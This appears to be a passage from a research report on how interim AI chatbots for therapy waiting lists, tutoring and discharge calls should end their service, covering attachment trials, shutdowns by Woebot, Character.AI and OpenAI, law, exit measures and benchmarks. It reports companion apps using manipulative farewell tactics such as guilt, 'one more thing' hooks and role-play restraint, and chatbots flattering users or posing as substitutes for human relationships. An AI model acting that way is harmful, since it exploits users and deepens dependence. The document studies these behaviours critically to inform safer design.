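Kirk and colleagues saw signals of dependency in the 23% of participants whose separation distress grew over the month while they liked the AI less. A warm AI led to one extra case for every 23 people. The published odds ratios imply rates of about 25% with a warm AI and 21% with a cold one. The rate was about 27% for people who had personal conversations with a warm AI and 18% for those who debated policy with a cold one.

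Even when a cold AI debated policy, the pattern was about two thirds as common as with the most companion-like combination. "Dependency" is too strong a word for this pattern, because the trial did not follow people afterwards to see how they managed without the AI.

In one trial, people who had used a warm AI for a month said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. Personal conversations raised this by 7.5 points. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how such an effect could build up, arguing that good experiences with AI make people more inclined to turn to it next time and less inclined to turn to other people. If that is right, a warm interim AI could make a patient more likely to move on to ChatGPT than to a therapist. However, the trial measured people's intentions rather than what they later did, and it found no decline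 in social health.

### Choosing to say goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time, but 44% chose to say goodbye.

Saying goodbye is an imperfect measure of attachment. People who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 compared with 35.9), but the average difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but also fairly common with the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

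Some people who said goodbye were probably just being polite. People who had used the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had used it once, which suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. A goodbye isn't a bad sign, since therapists plan for one. An interim AI could offer a short final conversation to anyone who wants it, as long as it responds kindly.

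### Apps that resist a farewell

Some companion apps respond to goodbyes by trying to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell and classified the app's reply.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, were manipulative. The researchers then tested five of the tactics and a plain goodbye on 1,161 people who had just chatted with an AI for 15 minutes.

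| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages people sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
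| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

The researchers say that the tactics raised engagement after a farewell by up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages after the promise of "one more thing". The time people stayed rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of those who replied, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

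The experiment may exaggerate the effect on people who need to leave, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Staying an extra minute and a half also doesn't amount to dependence. When the researchers retested the most effective tactic, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The tactic therefore doesn't seem to require much attachment, so lingering after a farewell is a poor measure of it.

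De Freitas and colleagues think the difference between Flourish and the other apps reflects what their designers wanted. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and Chai was the least manipulative of the other five even though it carried advertising. Some of the replies may also have come from the fictional characters that users talk to on these apps. A service can protect its patients without settling this by sending a chatbot test farewells, as the researchers did, before buying it.

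User feedback may not reveal the problem. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The restraint reply raised this from 46 to 74 out of 100. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, left it almost unchanged at 43, one of the lowest scores for any tactic.

### How warm an interim AI should be

A therapy chatbot probably needs some bond with patients to keep them using it. Warmth made people feel more understood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so removing it would lose that benefit. Therabot's users reported a strong bond and improved, but that doesn't show the bond caused the improvement.

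A chatbot may not need to form a lasting bond with someone to help them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a single session with a chatbot produced a sustained reduction in distress, compared with only completing questionnaires. But a breakup is a more limited problem than months of depression. Researchers still need to run a trial that gives patients the same therapy from a warmer or a cooler chatbot, then compares both their symptoms and how they cope when the therapy ends.

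Until then, a service has to decide on particular features, and researchers have tested some of these much better than others:

| Design choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Claims to have feelings | Kirk and colleagues tested these only as part of a warm manner. De Freitas and colleagues tested a claim of need in reply to a farewell, which kept people longer. |
| Talks about itself | Tested only as part of a warm manner. |
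| Remembers the person | Tested separately. It had no effect on appeal and mostly none on attachment. |
| Replies to farewells | Tested directly. A plain goodbye let people leave soonest. |
| Encourages contact with people | Neither research team tested this. |

The trial can't show which part of a warm manner makes people sad to leave, because the same steering made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter the user. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. Some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

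It still seems sensible for a chatbot to leave out claims of feeling and stories about its own life. It can remember that a patient dreads Sunday evenings, and ask how the last one went, without saying that it missed the patient. This is only a reasonable guess about how to keep the useful part of the bond, but such claims are also untrue or at best unsupported, which gives a health service another reason to avoid them.

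Memory seems safer than one might expect, since it had no detectable effect on most measures of attachment. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, and this improved some aspects of how they related to it. It also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. The memory consisted of summaries of short conversations over four weeks, so the result may not hold for an AI that has talked with someone for years. For an interim AI, the benefit of not making patients repeat themselves probably outweighs the risk.

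By default, an AI should answer a farewell with a plain goodbye. If someone has just mentioned suicide, or a discharged patient has described chest pain, the AI should instead ask them to stay, say at once why, and offer to connect them with a human. It should not try to keep them there by hinting at something interesting to come.

Encouraging people to see others is the choice most relevant to a handoff, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found a link between such suggestions and reaching out to others, but couldn't show that one caused the other. A trial could easily randomise these suggestions.

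The right amount of warmth also depends on the role. An automated caller checking on blood pressure tablets has little need to seem like a friend. People rated cold AI as equally helpful and were almost as comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it. A tutor can be friendly about a pupil's progress without claiming to enjoy their company. For a therapy chatbot, I would start somewhat cooler than the peak at λ = 0.5 and check that patients still feel understood.

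Making a warm AI turn cold as the handoff approaches would be a mistake. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who complained to an AI companion that it had stopped sending "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems." *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. A patient could experience a sudden loss of warmth as rejection, just when they need the confidence to meet somebody new.

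## Notice, tapering and closure when the service ends

A patient whose chatbot suddenly turns curt may wonder what they did wrong. Announcing the service's end date in advance prevents this, but the clinic can only announce an ending it knows about. When a grant runs out or a supplier fails, the clinic may find out on the same day as its patients.

### How endings differ

Kelly and colleagues classify endings by whether the developer planned them and whether users heard in time to prepare.

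| | Users told in advance | Users not told |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A scheduled end date, with contact gradually reduced | An update or paywall that changes the AI without warning |
| Unplanned | A security incident that forces a shutdown at short notice | A server failure or insolvency that cuts off access at once |

In any of the four cases, users might lose access completely or find that the AI behaves differently. A model update that engineers spent months preparing can therefore feel as abrupt to a patient as a crash.

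An ending announced in advance can still come without warning for some people. If a clinic emails everyone six weeks before a service ends, a patient who never opens the email gets no notice. A service should therefore treat people as notified only once they have acknowledged the message, and phone those who haven't.

A clinic can prevent some of the worst endings through the terms of its contract. It could require the supplier to keep the same model version during a patient's wait, give a minimum period of notice, and set aside enough money to run the service for that period if the company fails. Preparing a written closing message in advance would cost almost nothing.

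### Telling people at the start

Kelly and colleagues want people to know before their first conversation how long the AI will be available, what would end its role, what risks its withdrawal might carry and what support they will have afterwards. The service should repeat this information from time to time, since few people remember a consent screen three months later.

A waiting-list service can rarely give patients an end date on the first day, because the length of the wait is uncertain. But it can promise them how it will end. For example, the chatbot could explain that it is an AI for people waiting for therapy, that it will stop a few weeks after regular sessions begin, and that the patient will get six weeks' notice.

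Being so open could have a downside. Huang and colleagues suspected that calling a programme temporary made it less effective. Kelly and colleagues raise the same possibility for chatbots, calling it a "spoiler" or nocebo effect, in which expecting a bad result helps to bring it about. They think it could also weaken the user's bond with the chatbot.

Kelly and colleagues reply that time-limited therapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones, citing a 2012 meta-analysis by Joshua Swift and Roger Greenberg that pooled 669 studies of therapy with human therapists. Knowing when therapy will end might encourage clients to get on with the work, and some people may prefer a shorter treatment.

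However, part of the difference could arise because longer therapies give clients more time to leave. If 3% of the remaining clients left each week, whatever they knew about the ending, an eight-week therapy would lose 22% of its clients (1 − 0.97⁸) and a 20-week therapy would lose 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). The definition of dropout matters too, because a client who leaves after eight sessions has completed an eight-session therapy but may count as a dropout from an open-ended one. The comparison is also between studies whose clients and therapists differed in other ways.

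The dropout figures are therefore weak evidence that announcing an end helps, though they count against the fear that a known end drives people away. A better reason to disclose the end is that people are entitled to know that a support they are about to rely on will stop. A trial could still compare honest ways of telling them. One group might hear that the chatbot is "only available while you wait", and another that it will help them prepare for therapy and finish once therapy is under way.

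### From first notice to last conversation

The rest of Kelly and colleagues' method is a set of steps that a service can combine, drawn mostly from psychotherapy, research on behaviour change and common sense. Nobody has tested the full set, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs validation.

Two of their examples of harm from endings don't show what happens when a service takes an AI away. They cite a 2017 Woebot trial as evidence of relapse, but the trial took no measurements after people lost the chatbot. They also describe the suicide of a Belgian teenager, but the article they cite is about a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion service, over a death in the United States.

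The ending starts with notice, followed by repeated reminders. Kelly and colleagues recommend that each reminder state the timetable, what will change and what help will remain. They don't set a minimum notice period. A reminder can also start a short planning conversation, which makes it more useful than a banner counting down the days.

Contact then becomes less frequent. Kelly and colleagues recommend both tapering and fading. A service that combines them has to decide which takes priority if a patient still can't manage a bad night alone in the week when contact is due to halve.

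One proposal is to let users adjust the pace of tapering. Its proponents admit that the support is indirect, since it comes from a meta-analysis in which personalised digital programmes were more engaging and effective. That isn't evidence about endings, and someone who dreads the ending could postpone it forever. A reasonable compromise is to let the person choose which contacts to drop first and allow one extension, after which a human reviews the case.

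Patients may also need help with the urge to reopen the app. Kelly and colleagues suggest borrowing from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to notice a craving or a painful thought without acting on it. Someone who wants to message the chatbot at midnight might practise letting the urge pass while doing something they value. Good evidence supports the therapy for addiction, but no one has shown that it helps people stop using a chatbot.

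The final conversation should review what the person has achieved and which skills worked, then settle a plan for coping afterwards. When there is no time to taper, a short closing message can still acknowledge that people relied on the service, explain why it is ending and treat sadness as a normal reaction. It should also point to help that remains available.

Users should be able to keep a record after the service ends. Kelly and colleagues propose an export of the conversation history with a short summary of goals, skills, progress and what to do in a relapse or crisis. Unlike the handoff note for a clinician, this record is for the user, who might need it at two in the morning.

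Deleting the conversations doesn't remove what the AI has learned about someone. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) treats retirement as a design stage for robots that adapt to their users, and includes learned models of the user among the things to archive or delete. An AI tutor's estimate of a pupil's weaknesses is the same kind of record. It could be useful to the next teacher, but the school should keep it only if it has decided to.

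For referral, Kelly and colleagues want a directory of local options, including cheap clinics and peer groups. The user would pick one, identify what might get in the way and choose a first step.

People with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, substance problems or a recent crisis would get a longer taper if possible, earlier referral, safety check-ins and human oversight. The service needs to identify these people before the ending begins, because an insolvent supplier won't do it in its last week. A longer taper shouldn't delay human care, since anyone too unwell to lose the chatbot probably needs more than the chatbot already.

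### What people believe about the ending

Most of these steps assume that people understand what is happening to them. In an MIT study from February 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people interpret an ending that nobody has explained. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and chatbots, of which 307,717 still had text to analyse. They used GPT-5 mini to find posts that seemed to be about endings, including changes to a companion's behaviour, then read about 800 posts, stopping when new ones added nothing to their categories.

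The automatic selection was rough. In a test on 500 posts, the model found 41 of the 50 that the researchers had identified as about endings, but it also flagged 27 others. It flagged 14% of the posts in that test and 28% of the full collection, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The total of 86,551 flagged posts is therefore a poor guide to how common these experiences are, and the findings are based on the posts that people read.

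Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and the software that ran it. If they blamed the company for a change, they tended to believe the real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", as one put it, and they looked for ways to rescue it. If they thought the companion itself had changed, they were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept its loss.

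Whether people saw the change as final mattered in a similar way. People who thought they could reverse the change kept trying to fix it, sometimes for a long time. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a new system, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who saw the loss as final more often reflected on it and moved on. People who spoke of a companion's "death" didn't always see it as final, and some talked about reincarnating the companion on another platform.

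Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach closure more easily, even when it hurt. One had set rules that included "no 'one last message'" and made sure not to face the loss alone. But people who choose to leave may already be more ready to, so giving everyone an "end" button might not have the same effect. The study may also underrepresent people who have accepted the loss, because they have less reason to post on Reddit than people seeking help to repair a companion.

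The researchers turned their findings into four design principles:

- Closure, not ambiguous loss: make the ending explicit and let the user start it. Ambiguous loss is a psychologist's term for a loss that people can't confirm, as when a companion still answers but seems to be someone else.
- Restoration, not rumination: leave room for grief, but also direct people towards new activities and relationships. This follows a theory that healthy grieving moves back and forth between the two.
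- Practice, not artificial intimacy: label role-play as fiction, limit it, and use it to rehearse conversations with real people.
- Relatedness, not dependency: show users what they have managed with other people and help them contact someone.

The mock-ups show the companion as a cloud because clouds form and disappear. After a user overcomes anxiety and contacts a friend, the app invites them to consider finishing. On another screen, the cloud itself proposes the ending, which fits awkwardly with the principle that the user should decide. The researchers have not evaluated any of the designs. They also acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to move to, so an app that celebrates their departure could leave them with nothing.

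An interim AI's closing message should say who decided to end the service, why, and whether the chatbot could return. It should also make clear that the patient did nothing to cause the ending. If staff don't yet know whether funding will continue, they should tell patients the date when they will know.

Some users in the study fed their saved histories into another AI to bring the companion back, although Kelly and colleagues hope that a saved history will comfort people and help them let go. People should still be able to keep a copy of their conversations. A service can give them the short plan by default and provide the full log separately on request.

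### How three companies did it

Real endings have included some of these steps, but none of the following had all of them.

| Ending | Notice | Taper | Conversations | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot's app, June 2025 | About nine weeks | None reported | Downloadable until the closing date | No replacement reported |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days | Daily time limit, reduced in stages | Old chats still readable | Videos, stories and streams with characters |
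| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | None | Kept in the user's account | Newer models with adjustable tone |
| Character.AI's bankruptcy, from October 2026 | Immediate notice of a possible closure | None | Adults' chats due to pass to the buyer | Service due to continue for adults |

Woebot's closure is the closest case to an interim AI's service ending. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that the company emailed users about the closure, let them download their history until 30 June and promised to anonymise account data after 31 July. The year before, the American provider Virtua Health had begun offering a version of Woebot to patients, including some who were waiting for an appointment. Nine weeks' notice is enough for a patient whose therapy starts next month, but one with four months left to wait would lose the app about two months before it begins.

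Downloads also stopped the day the app shut down, so anyone who missed the emails lost the chance to make one. Abridge, which makes software that documents medical conversations, gave users more time when it retired its consumer app. After 18 August 2025, it asked users to contact its support team for exports, but it accepted requests until the end of that year and set permanent deletion for 30 January 2026. A health service could easily do the same, since keeping files for a few months is much cheaper than keeping a chatbot running.

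Character.AI's withdrawal of chat from minors is the only one of the four that tapered. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and that, until then, it would impose a daily limit that started at two hours and then fell (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers who chatted for five hours a day felt the limit immediately, but those who chatted for 20 minutes may not have noticed any change until the last days. A taper based on each person's use would prepare more of them.

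EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still read their earlier chats after the ban. The new features kept them on the platform with the same characters, which may have softened the loss but didn't hand them off to people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues regard the ban as much needed, but quote users who found it "absolute hell".

OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then quickly restored it for paying users after they protested. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that people who liked its warmth could now adjust the tone of newer models. Users kept their accounts and conversations, but a different model would answer them.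 OpenAI communicated the second ending much better than the first, but its earlier reversal had given people a reason to hope that protest would work again.

Character.AI's bankruptcy left users uncertain whether the service would end. On 12 October 2026, the company told them in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it was still running the platform and hoped to find a buyer, but that the platform would otherwise close. It also linked to support resources. The formal notice would have offered little to a distressed user. It was a court document, which the company reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on 5 November, and under it anyone who objected to the sale had 13 days to file a written objection with a court in Delaware.

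On 2 December, after seven weeks, Character.ai announced a winning bidder in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults are due to keep their accounts, characters and chats under the new owner, but minors' accounts and data will not transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The company did not say in the announcement whether minors could download their chats first, or when it would delete them.

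Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block the Character.AI sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that the company had promised users never to sell their data. The company replies that this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the chats are moving with the service. Even so, another company will soon hold conversations that users entrusted to Character.AI. A clinic's contract should therefore specify who gets patients' conversations if the supplier fails.

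### What the law requires

American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with reminders and crises. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both when an interaction starts and every three hours if it continues. The opening reminder is required at most once a day. Both laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

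As passed, neither law requires a companion service to give notice before it closes, provide a taper, or give users a final copy of their conversations. Other laws cover parts of this. In California, customers who subscribed online must be able to cancel online. Residents can also ask larger businesses for a copy of their personal data, but this right is of little use once nobody is left to answer the request.

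China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. Providers would have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would need an easy way to exit and would have to stop when a user asked to leave, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. Providers would also have to take steps such as giving advance notice when they withdraw a service. The draft set no minimum notice period, and a provider would need to check the final text for changes.

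A health service can't rely on any of these laws to produce a good ending. For example, a patient could be reminded every three hours that a chatbot isn't human and still not know that it will be gone in March.

### A six-week example

The following plan is an untested illustration. Leila is an invented patient who has used a waiting-list chatbot most evenings for three months, mainly for worry that keeps her awake. She has just received a date for her first regular therapy session, in the fourth week of the plan. The chatbot will remain available for two weeks after that session, so that a cancellation doesn't leave her without support.

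| Week | Check-ins from the chatbot | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every evening | The chatbot gives the end date and the reason, and asks what she would miss. A named coordinator confirms that she has read the notice. |
| 2 | Five evenings | She chooses which evenings to drop. They pick two techniques worth keeping: postponing worry until a set time, and getting out of bed when she can't sleep. |
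| 3 | Three evenings | They write a one-page plan for bad nights. She also checks the separate note for her therapist and removes a remark about her sister. |
| 4 | Two evenings | Therapy begins. The next day, the chatbot asks whether the session took place. |
| 5 | One evening | She tries the plan before opening the app, then reviews how it went. She drafts a message inviting a friend for a walk. |
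| 6 | One closing conversation | They review what changed and what remains hard. She downloads her plan, and the chatbot says a plain goodbye. |
| 8 | None | The coordinator phones to ask how she is sleeping and whether therapy is continuing. |

Only the check-ins that the chatbot starts taper off. Leila can still open it herself at any time, including on a bad night, until the end of week six. If she uses it more as the check-ins become less frequent, the coordinator should ask her why before the end date.

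The countdown stops if therapy doesn't begin, and restarts once it does. If Leila mentions suicide or gets markedly worse, the coordinator contacts her the same day and a clinician decides what should happen to the plan. She can also ask for one two-week extension without proving she needs it.

The call in week eight is there because separation distress may rise mostly at the very end, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. She can download her plan for another three months. If the supplier failed in week three, the service would send its prepared closing message and the latest version of the plan, and the coordinator would phone the patients at highest risk first.

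Six weeks' notice would be far too long for an automated caller that rings a discharged patient four times. On the first call, it could say how many more calls there will be, and on the last, it could confirm whom to ring about new symptoms. An AI tutor covering a vacancy could follow the school calendar and include a lesson where pupils meet the new teacher while the tutor is still available. If the new teacher never arrives, the school should tell the pupils and postpone the tutor's departure.

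## How to measure the quality of an exit

A phone call in week eight would show how Leila is getting on, but a service with thousands of patients also needs figures it can compare. It probably already has usage, satisfaction and symptom scores from the app, but none of these distinguishes a good exit from a bad one. Usage falls to zero after either. Satisfaction can be misleading. At Trent, people preferred the chatbot whose users missed more appointments, and in the robot trial, Meng and colleagues found that children who kept the robot gave it 98 out of 100 for usability while their interest in people fell. Symptom scores from the app show how people do with its help, much as practice scores did for the pupils who then did worse in unaided exams. The symptom scores also stop when the person leaves, which is when the service needs them most.

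### Eight measures

A service can judge an exit with a few measures, most of which need data from outside the AI. The timings here are suggestions.

| Measure | How and when | How a service or supplier could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at human help among people who still need it | Attendance records plus a check of need, 4 and 12 weeks after the planned handoff | Count bookings as arrivals, or class people who disappear as recovered |
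| Time without support | Days between the last day of AI access and the first proper session with a human | Leave the chatbot switched on with nobody reading its alerts, or count a two-minute welcome call as a session |
| Whether the human used the summary | After the first session, ask the therapist what it changed and the patient what they had to repeat | Count every summary that someone opened |
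| Symptoms after the handoff | The service's usual questionnaire, sent by the service to everyone, 4 and 12 weeks later | Report only the people who stayed in therapy |
| Ability without the AI | A new task done alone, a few weeks after the AI has gone | Test on the last day, or train people on the test questions |
| Separation distress | A few questions on the last day, then one and four weeks later | Ask before people know that the AI is leaving |
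| Return to the AI | Logins, plus a question about other chatbots, at 4 and 12 weeks | Block old accounts and ignore ChatGPT |
| Contact with other people | Days in the past week on which the person confided in someone or asked for help, at the start, at the exit and 12 weeks later | Count the chatbot's suggestions instead of actual contacts |

For a waiting list, the most important of these measures is the share of people still needing help who arrive. *The effect of managed transition on the proportion of young people transitioning* reports trial results for 793 young people leaving child mental health services in eight countries. Some clinics gave their usual care, and others trained staff to identify who was approaching the age limit and assess whether they were ready to move. After 15 months, 24.9% of those with a managed transition were in adult care, compared with 14.2% of the rest.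 Among those who needed to move or were still unwell, the figures were 32.3% and 16.4%. Counting everyone therefore understated the benefit, at 11 percentage points instead of 16. It also obscured the worrying result that two thirds of the people in need were not in adult care even after a managed transition.

A service should report how many people in need went more than, say, 14 days without support after the AI's role ended. The average time to reach a human leaves out people who never reach one, so it improves whenever the hardest cases drop out.

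For an AI tutor, the most important measure is what the student can do without it. A school can test this with unfamiliar equations three weeks after the tutoring ends. A hospital might ask a patient to explain what each tablet is for and which symptoms are urgent. It should also check whether someone resolved any problem the automated caller found. Coping with worry is harder to test on demand, so a waiting-list service would have to ask what the person did on their last bad night and whether it helped.

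Evaluators should not set targets for separation distress or return to the AI. Low distress might mean that the ending went well or that users didn't like the chatbot, and a final goodbye can be just politeness. Someone who returns after a relapse may be following the exit plan. Both measures are more informative when evaluators also measure contact with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less human interaction, so a person who returns to the AI and sees fewer friends is a greater concern than one who only returns.

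A service should publish the eight results separately. If it combined them into one score, a rise in summaries opened could offset a fall in the number of people who reached a therapist.

### Questionnaires from other transitions

No questionnaire appears to exist for people leaving an AI, but clinics that move teenagers into adult care have had a similar problem for years. Many use the Transition Readiness Assessment Questionnaire (TRAQ), which covers managing medicines, keeping appointments, tracking health issues and talking with health professionals. Young people report what they do rather than what they know, and each answer scores from 1 ("No, I do not know how") to 5 ("Yes, I always do this when I need to") (Hopson, Phalen and Wood, 2026). *TRAQ in clinical practice*, the same paper, recommends repeating the questionnaire every six months from the age of 12 to 14, and treats an average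 of 4 or more in each area as a sign that the person is ready.

An interim AI could use this format to ask whether someone books their own appointments or can tell a therapist that an exercise isn't working. But an average score could hide a serious gap. Someone who scored 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 on five questions would average 4, even if the 1 was for telling a doctor about new symptoms. Any skill that affects safety should have its own minimum score.

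Self-reported readiness is also a poor basis for ending support automatically. Hopson and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire, say the evidence that it predicts later outcomes is emerging. In *Evaluating a Standardized Transition of Care Process for Pediatric Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, patients who moved to adult care at their first transition visit averaged 83 points, compared with 64 for those who stayed. The difference shows that the clinic moved patients with higher scores, but not that those patients did well afterwards. Patients also scored higher when their parents were absent. These patients may have been older, or may have rated themselves more generously without a parent there to disagree.

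Other readiness scales have similar weaknesses. *A COSMIN Systematic Review of Transition Readiness Assessment Tools for Adolescents* (Vanzi, De Maria and colleagues, 2026) examined ten scales used in type 1 diabetes and found moderate-quality evidence for only one. It recommends testing whether the scales predict what happens after the move to adult care. A service could use a readiness scale to plan conversations while it collects data on whether the scale predicts those outcomes.

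The Transition Readiness and Appropriateness Measure (TRAM) is a closer model for deciding who still needs help. It came from the same project as the trial of teenagers leaving child services. *Odyssée*, the protocol for a French study of 17-year-olds in psychiatric care, lists symptoms, daily functioning, risky behaviour and satisfaction with care among the things TRAM covers. TRAM assesses whether a move is appropriate as well as whether the person is ready, so it could help a waiting-list service separate people who no longer need therapy from those who need it but dread going.

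Hospitals can use the much shorter three-item Care Transitions Measure, which asks whether staff took the patient's preferences into account, and whether the patient understood how to look after their health and why they were taking each medicine. According to *Validity and Reliability of the Chinese Version of the Care Transition Measure*, scores differ between patients who later return to hospital and those who don't. *Do Post Discharge Phone Calls Improve Care Transitions?* describes a trial in which the measure was the main outcome and patients answered it within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have returned to hospital by then, which could make them remember the discharge less favourably. Asking after one week would reduce this problem.

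### Testing a chatbot on simulated users

A service can test how a chatbot handles endings before patients use it. Several recent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) examine whether chatbots encourage human relationships or try to prolong conversations. *INTIMA* (2025) records whether a reply suggests talking to a human or presents the chatbot as better than a human. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives low marks both for fostering dependence and for coldly telling someone to consult a professional.

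*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. A third were sent to ChatGPT by its users, and the rest were rewritten versions of such messages. When a message gave the models an opening to present themselves as a replacement for human connection, they did so 63% of the time on average. The researchers chose messages that had already drawn bad replies from older models, so the rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. Newer models vary widely, with Grok-4.7 breaking the researchers' rules in 13.8% of all checks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%.

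*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations of up to six turns with an AI playing teenagers and adults. The models passed the test of coaching people to set boundaries and confide in someone they trusted 93.3% of the time. But they avoided encouraging isolation in only 23.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%. That last test may be too strict for an interim AI, because an automated caller, for example, should invite a patient to report new symptoms. A service would need a version that distinguishes useful invitations from those meant only to keep the user engaged.

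Simulation is especially useful for situations that would be unethical to stage with patients. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

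Repeating the recommendation to get help isn't necessarily better, and Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them. A service testing a chatbot could count how often the chatbot asks this, since the answer might be something that staff can fix, such as the cost of travel.

### What simulations leave out

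The scores in these benchmarks depend on the judge. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play users who became steadily more attached to eight models over up to 12 turns. Two AIs, one of which had also played the users, judged each reply on criteria including whether it endorsed the chatbot as a substitute for people or introduced emotion that the user hadn't asked for, such as distress at the end of a session. The judges ranked the eight models almost identically, but they disagreed on 10 of the 24 planned tests of whether pressure from the user made a model behave worse. One judge gave the best possible score to 52% of replies and the other to 9%. A service can therefore use such a test to choose between two chatbots, but a pass mark means little unless the judge stays the same.

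The simulated users are a bigger problem, because they may cooperate much more than real people do. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,490 tutoring chats from benchmarks and real courses. It scored how far students took up the tutor's questions and hints, from −1 (always ignored) to +1 (always followed). Four benchmarks, most of which used simulated students, had averages from 0.59 to 0.80. Two tutors that gave similar guidance to real university students averaged 0.30 and 0.36. A third averaged 0.68, but its developers had selected examples of effective use.

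In real courses, students cooperated somewhat more with tutors that guided them more, but the link was weak. Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring a hint isn't always bad, since a student may know exactly what they need. They also found that real students left chats and came back much later, often with a different topic, whereas most benchmarks assume one continuous conversation about one problem.

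The same mismatch probably affects handoffs. A simulated patient who agrees to see a nurse has completed the scenario, but a real one still has to answer the follow-up call. A service can make the test harder by basing its simulated patients on real records, including people who give one-word answers, change the subject or stop replying. But Varadarajan and colleagues note that no simulated evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. A service has good reason to fix or reject a chatbot that fails a simulation, but passing doesn't show whether patients will reach a therapist, which is the most important outcome.

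### A trial with three groups

To find out, researchers need to randomise the ending as well as the chatbot. They could divide people on a therapy waiting list into three groups:

- Usual waiting: whatever the service offers now.
- Abrupt stop: a chatbot that works normally until its last day, then closes with a standard message.
- Planned handoff: the same chatbot for the same length of time, with notice, tapering, a summary that the patient can correct, and an introduction to the therapist.

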